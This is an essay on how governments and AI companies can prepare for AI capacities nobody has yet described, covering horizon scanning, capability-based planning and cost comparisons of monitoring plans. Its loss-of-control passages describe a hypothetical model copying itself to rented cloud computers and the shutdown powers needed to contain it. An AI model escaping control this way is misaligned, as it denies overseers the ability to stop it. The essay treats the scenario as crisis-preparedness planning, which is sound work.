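### How a horizon scan runs

Horizon scanning is an organised search for new developments whose importance most experts and decision-makers don't yet recognise. Dannemand Andersen, Bevolo and Ilevbare (2023), in *Technology Foresight for Public Funding of Innovation*, describe several scans, which followed roughly these steps:

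1. **Sources.** For a study of AI in cybersecurity, the scanners read academic papers, analysed publication and patent data, interviewed experts and went to conferences.
2. **Collection.** A project on the future of England's health and care workforce found more than 300 technologies, partly by searching the web and reading reports from other countries.
3. **Sorting.** The health project cut these to 198 that were relevant to the UK. Experts in focus groups and workshops then chose ten.
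4. **Interpretation.** The team worked out what the ten technologies would mean for staff and their training.

The choice of sources matters because people tend to notice what already fits their worldview. Sitra's *Weak signals* advises against relying on newspaper front pages and suggests exhibitions, conferences and holiday travel. Forecasters of human-AI capacities might similarly spend a few hours watching how unusually productive users work.

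Interpretation is often the hardest step, and *Building Hyper-Awareness* calls it the weakest link. The paper examines 139 small trial projects that a German mobility company ran with new ventures. A trial is useful when nobody has the right concept yet, because people can see what something does before they agree on what it is.

### Where sorting loses what is new

Suppose that in 2019 an employee of our software company had reported the trick with GPT-2 and the French sentences. If the scanning form had asked for a category, she would have chosen "translation software", and the report would have gone to somebody who judged how well the program translated. The form had no category for the important part, which was that someone could set a general program's task by giving it worked examples.

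An "other" box would have preserved the report, but mixed it with a hundred unrelated ones. The loss becomes permanent if the company keeps only the number of reports in each category. It could instead keep the reports in the employees' own words and reread them whenever somebody adds a category.

It could also sort by something other than subject. The EU project iKnow classed issues as continuing, ending, re-emerging or new, which a reader can often judge without having a name for the issue. Dannemand Andersen and colleagues raise the possibility of having software group documents by similarity, with no fixed categories. This helps only if the similarity that matters shows up in the text. The GPT-2 report would probably still have been grouped with reports about translation.

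### How well scanning works

The best available record comes from conservation. UNEP-WCMC's *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* describes an annual exercise in which scientists, policymakers and practitioners choose issues that could affect wildlife over the next decade. *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2025* (2024) reports that participants cut 96 topics to 15.

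*Ten Years On* reviews what became of the 15 topics from the first scan, in 2009. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged. So 11 of 15, or 73%, had at least moderate effects, though with so few topics, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 89%. The scanners also judged their own list, using the scientific literature and news reports.

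A list can be accurate and still miss most of the issues that turn out to matter. If 40 new issues mattered for conservation over those ten years, the scan caught 11 of them, or 28%. Nobody knows whether the true number is 20 or 100, because finding out would require a list of the issues that the scanners missed. The 81 topics that the panel rejected for 2025 offer a partial check. If a good share of them matter by 2035, the panel is rejecting topics it should keep.

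Horizon scanners' preference for specific topics can also exclude capacities that have no concept yet. The Applied Ecologist's *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019) reports that the most successful topics are specific, such as invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic, rather than vague. This is good advice for a panel that wants people to act on its list, but a new capacity often looks vague until someone has formed the concept for it, so a panel that rejects vague topics will reject some of the newest capacities.

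*Future-oriented technology analysis* (Cagnin, Havas and Saritas, 2013) concludes that nobody knows well enough which combination of methods works best in a given setting. The conservation scan's record doesn't answer that question, because nobody tried another method on the same task. The scan is at least cheap, with a budget of £9,000 a year.

### Planning from what a responder must be able to do

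A government can't rely entirely on a list of warnings, because some capacities will spread before anybody recognises them. It can also ask what it would need to be able to do in a crisis. Planners call this capability-based planning, and armed forces and homeland security agencies have used it for decades. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI.

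Preparing for capacities that cannot be listed differs from ranking threats by likelihood and impact and then preparing for the worst of them. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate a disease like COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread. The UK's security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away, or that officials expect to occur less than once in 100,000 years.

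The method begins with a library of scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues use four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyberattacks. They choose three yes-or-no questions for each class. For cyberattacks, the questions are whether somebody intends the harm, whether only a few actors have the AI capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. Three questions give $2^3 = 8$ combinations, and the researchers look for a scenario for each one, however unlikely. They do this to avoid overrepresenting one kind of scenario. American planners once used 15 national scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities was also skewed toward terrorism.

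A capability here is a function applied to a target, such as "contain" applied to "deployment", which means stopping people from using a system that is already available. The researchers identified 65. Raters then judge each one against each scenario:

| Rating | What the rater decides | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the scenario create a need for it? | Yes or no |
| Deployable | Could a competent government do it in time without special preparation? | Yes or no |
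| Necessary | Would the response fail without it, with no realistic substitute? | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness (E) | How much would it change the outcome? | 1 to 3 |
| Externalities (X) | How much harm or cost would the action itself cause? | 1 to 3 |

In one scenario, an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers. Officials would need to know who would detect this, which agency would take charge, and whether anyone could legally require the cloud company to shut the machines down. They can answer those questions today without estimating how likely the scenario is.

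A government then picks a rule for choosing among capabilities. The "no-regret" rule favours those that help in many scenarios without causing severe harm:

$$\text{score}(c) = \frac{\text{number of scenarios where } c \text{ is applicable},\; E \geq 2 \text{ and } X \leq 2}{\text{number of scenarios}}.$$

A different rule might count only scenarios where the capability is decisive (E = 3), or only those that threaten human survival. Because the ratings stay separate, the government can change the rule without asking the experts again.

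### What the pilot found

The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself, so it treats the results as tentative. Getting institutions to act and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule. But under the "decisive" rule, getting institutions to act fell to 0.04, or one scenario in 28, while containing deployment rose to 0.32, or nine in 28. Coordination helps a little in almost every scenario, and containment decides the outcome in a smaller number of them.

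The raters judged that a government could not improvise most of these capabilities in time. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power. It was smaller for biological threats (38%) and cyberattacks (36%), where existing institutions already provide some of what is needed.

In some loss-of-control scenarios, a government needed 12 of the 13 capabilities, and none of the 12 had a substitute. If it had a 90% chance of having each one ready, and these chances were independent, it would have all 12 only 28% of the time ($0.9^{12} \approx 0.28$). The yes-or-no rating probably exaggerates the risk of falling short, since a slow or partial shutdown is often better than none.

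Mengesha and colleagues also find that no British body is clearly responsible for working out what the government must be able to do about AI across departments. They recommend two inexpensive steps: naming a lead institution for each class of crisis, and checking in advance which contacts officials could call on at AI companies and allied regulators.

One way to test how far such a plan would help with a capacity nobody has described is to leave out one class of scenario and see whether the others still lead planners to the capabilities it requires. The pilot's figures allow a rough version of this test. Cyber scenarios required 11 of the 13 capabilities, and loss-of-control scenarios required all 13, so planners who had never thought of AI cyberattacks would still have listed all 11. This is encouraging, but 13 is a small sample, and the team drew up the capabilities with all four classes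 in mind.

The method handles new causes of harm better than new kinds of harm. A government that can shut down a data centre can do so whatever the system inside has learned. But all four classes describe harms that people already worry about, and a harm outside them might need a function missing from the list of 65. Somebody also has to recognise that something is wrong. The raters assume that a government uses a capability only once it would know to do so, and officials who lack the right concept may reach that point late.

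### Plans that wait for a threshold

AI companies have mostly prepared in another way, with if-then commitments. A company names a dangerous capacity, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model shows that capacity, the company applies safeguards it chose in advance. The company doesn't have to predict when a model will reach that point, and everybody can know beforehand who must do what.

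But it does have to name the capacity before writing a test for it. A dangerous way of working that nobody has described won't trigger anything, even if every listed test runs perfectly. People also argue about whether a model has crossed a threshold, as they did over Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research. Mengesha and colleagues add that companies set their thresholds in different places, and that outsiders can't reliably check them. In February 2026, Anthropic made any slowdown conditional on its rivals taking measures it could verify.

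Capability-based planning has the opposite weakness. A government can use it to decide what to have ready but not when to pay for it, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. A company could fill part of the gap with triggers based on effects. It could, for instance, promise to slow a release if more than 4% of sampled uses in a month are of a kind its reviewers have never seen, or if any single use costs customers over $1 million. The company doesn't have to name a capacity to set either trigger. But both go off later than a good test would, because somebody must already have used the capacity. They therefore suit harms that start small better than harms that could be catastrophic the first time.

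### Choosing while expecting to learn of new possibilities

To decide how much to spend on preparation, the company has to value outcomes it can't describe. Laurie Paul doubts that people can do this rationally for experiences such as becoming a parent, which change how they see their choices. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, reply that a prospective parent expects awareness growth. She may discover a kind of tiredness she has never imagined, or realise that she cares how sociable her child is. She can still ask how somebody exactly like her, but more aware, would judge the outcome.

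She usually won't know the answer, but she may be able to say which answers are more likely. Let $v^+_i$ be one of the ways she might value things later. The value today of an option f if event E occurs is then

$$v(f(E)) = \sum_i P(v^+_i)\, v^+_i(f(E)),$$

where E can be the catch-all. The formula assumes that only her awareness will change, that she expects her probabilities for the events to stay the same, and that she doesn't mind which values she ends up with. If she thinks the experience might also make her less sensible, she should average only over the versions of herself whose judgement she would respect.

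### A fixed plan and an adaptable one

The company that failed to list the most important use in two of six releases now has to choose how to monitor its next release. A fixed plan costs $4 million and pays for automatic checks on the listed uses. An adaptable plan costs $6 million and pays for fewer checks, plus reviewers who can investigate anything and engineers who can quickly withdraw a feature.

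If the most important use is on the list, the company expects to lose $3 million from misuse under the fixed plan and $4 million under the adaptable one. If it is not on the list, the company considers three judgements it might make afterwards:

| Later judgement of the unlisted use | Chance | Loss under the fixed plan | Loss under the adaptable plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuisance | 50% | $5 million | $2 million |
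| Serious | 30% | $25 million | $10 million |
| Very serious | 20% | $75 million | $30 million |
| Average | | $25 million | $10 million |

Let q be the chance that the most important use is unlisted. In millions of dollars, the total expected costs are

$$\text{fixed} = 4 + 3(1-q) + 25q = 7 + 22q, \qquad \text{adaptable} = 6 + 4(1-q) + 10q = 10 + 6q.$$

The two are equal when $16q = 3$, so q is about 19%.

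| Chance of an unlisted use | Fixed plan | Adaptable plan |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $8.1 million | $10.3 million |
| 15% | $10.3 million | $10.9 million |
| 33% | $14.3 million | $12.0 million |
| 60% | $20.2 million | $13.6 million |

The adaptable plan is cheaper than the fixed plan over most of the 15% to 60% range that the company's record suggested. At the bottom of the range it costs $0.6 million more, and at the top it saves $6.6 million. A manager who is sure that the list is nearly complete should choose the fixed plan, but she would have to explain the two misses.

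The result also depends on how much the reviewers help with unfamiliar uses. If they cut the average loss from an unlisted use by only $3 million, from $25 million to $22 million, the adaptable plan is worth its price only when q is above 75%.

There may be a cheaper way to keep the option open. Suppose the company adopts the fixed plan and pays $1 million to have reviewers on call. If an unlisted use appears, it pays them another $3 million and still loses $13 million because they start late. The expected cost is $8 + 16q$, which is lower than that of both other plans when q is between about 11% and 29%. This works only if somebody notices the use in time. If nobody does, the company loses the full $25 million in addition to what it paid the reviewers.

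### The cost of preparing for anything

Critics can object that general preparation is expensive and almost impossible to evaluate. A department can justify nearly any budget by pointing to dangers it can't describe. If the chance of a crisis is 5% a year, ten years will pass without one about 60% of the time. At 1% a year, that rises to about 90%. Ten quiet years are therefore weak evidence about whether the danger was real, and they don't show whether the preparations would have worked.

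The inputs are also guesses, although similar past decisions can inform them. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin suggested the lesson that when people intervene in the environment, unexpected things sometimes happen and are always bad. Steele and Stefánsson prefer narrower comparisons, since the surprises in a change of career may be moderately good or moderately bad. The company in the example can look up what its two unlisted uses cost. Two cases are little evidence for the three judgements in the table, but leaving unlisted uses out of the calculation would value them at zero, even though the two on record had costs.

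Measures differ greatly in the resources they require and the harm they could cause. A government can start by naming the official who would take charge, which takes almost no money or effort. Emergency powers to cut off computing are riskier because officials could misuse them or shut down services that people need. Mengesha and colleagues rate the harm an action causes separately from its effectiveness, so a government can see that harm before accepting it.

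Exercises can partly replace the missing track record. The UK tested 23 of its national response capabilities in 2026 and, for the first time, had a team look for weaknesses in them. To test preparation for unlisted threats, outsiders could write an exercise around a way of using AI that a few engineers know and the planners don't. Some teams in the exercise would have general preparation and others only plans for listed threats, and the outsiders would compare how long each took to notice the problem and contain it. If the generally prepared teams did no better over several exercises, the government should stop paying extra for general preparation.
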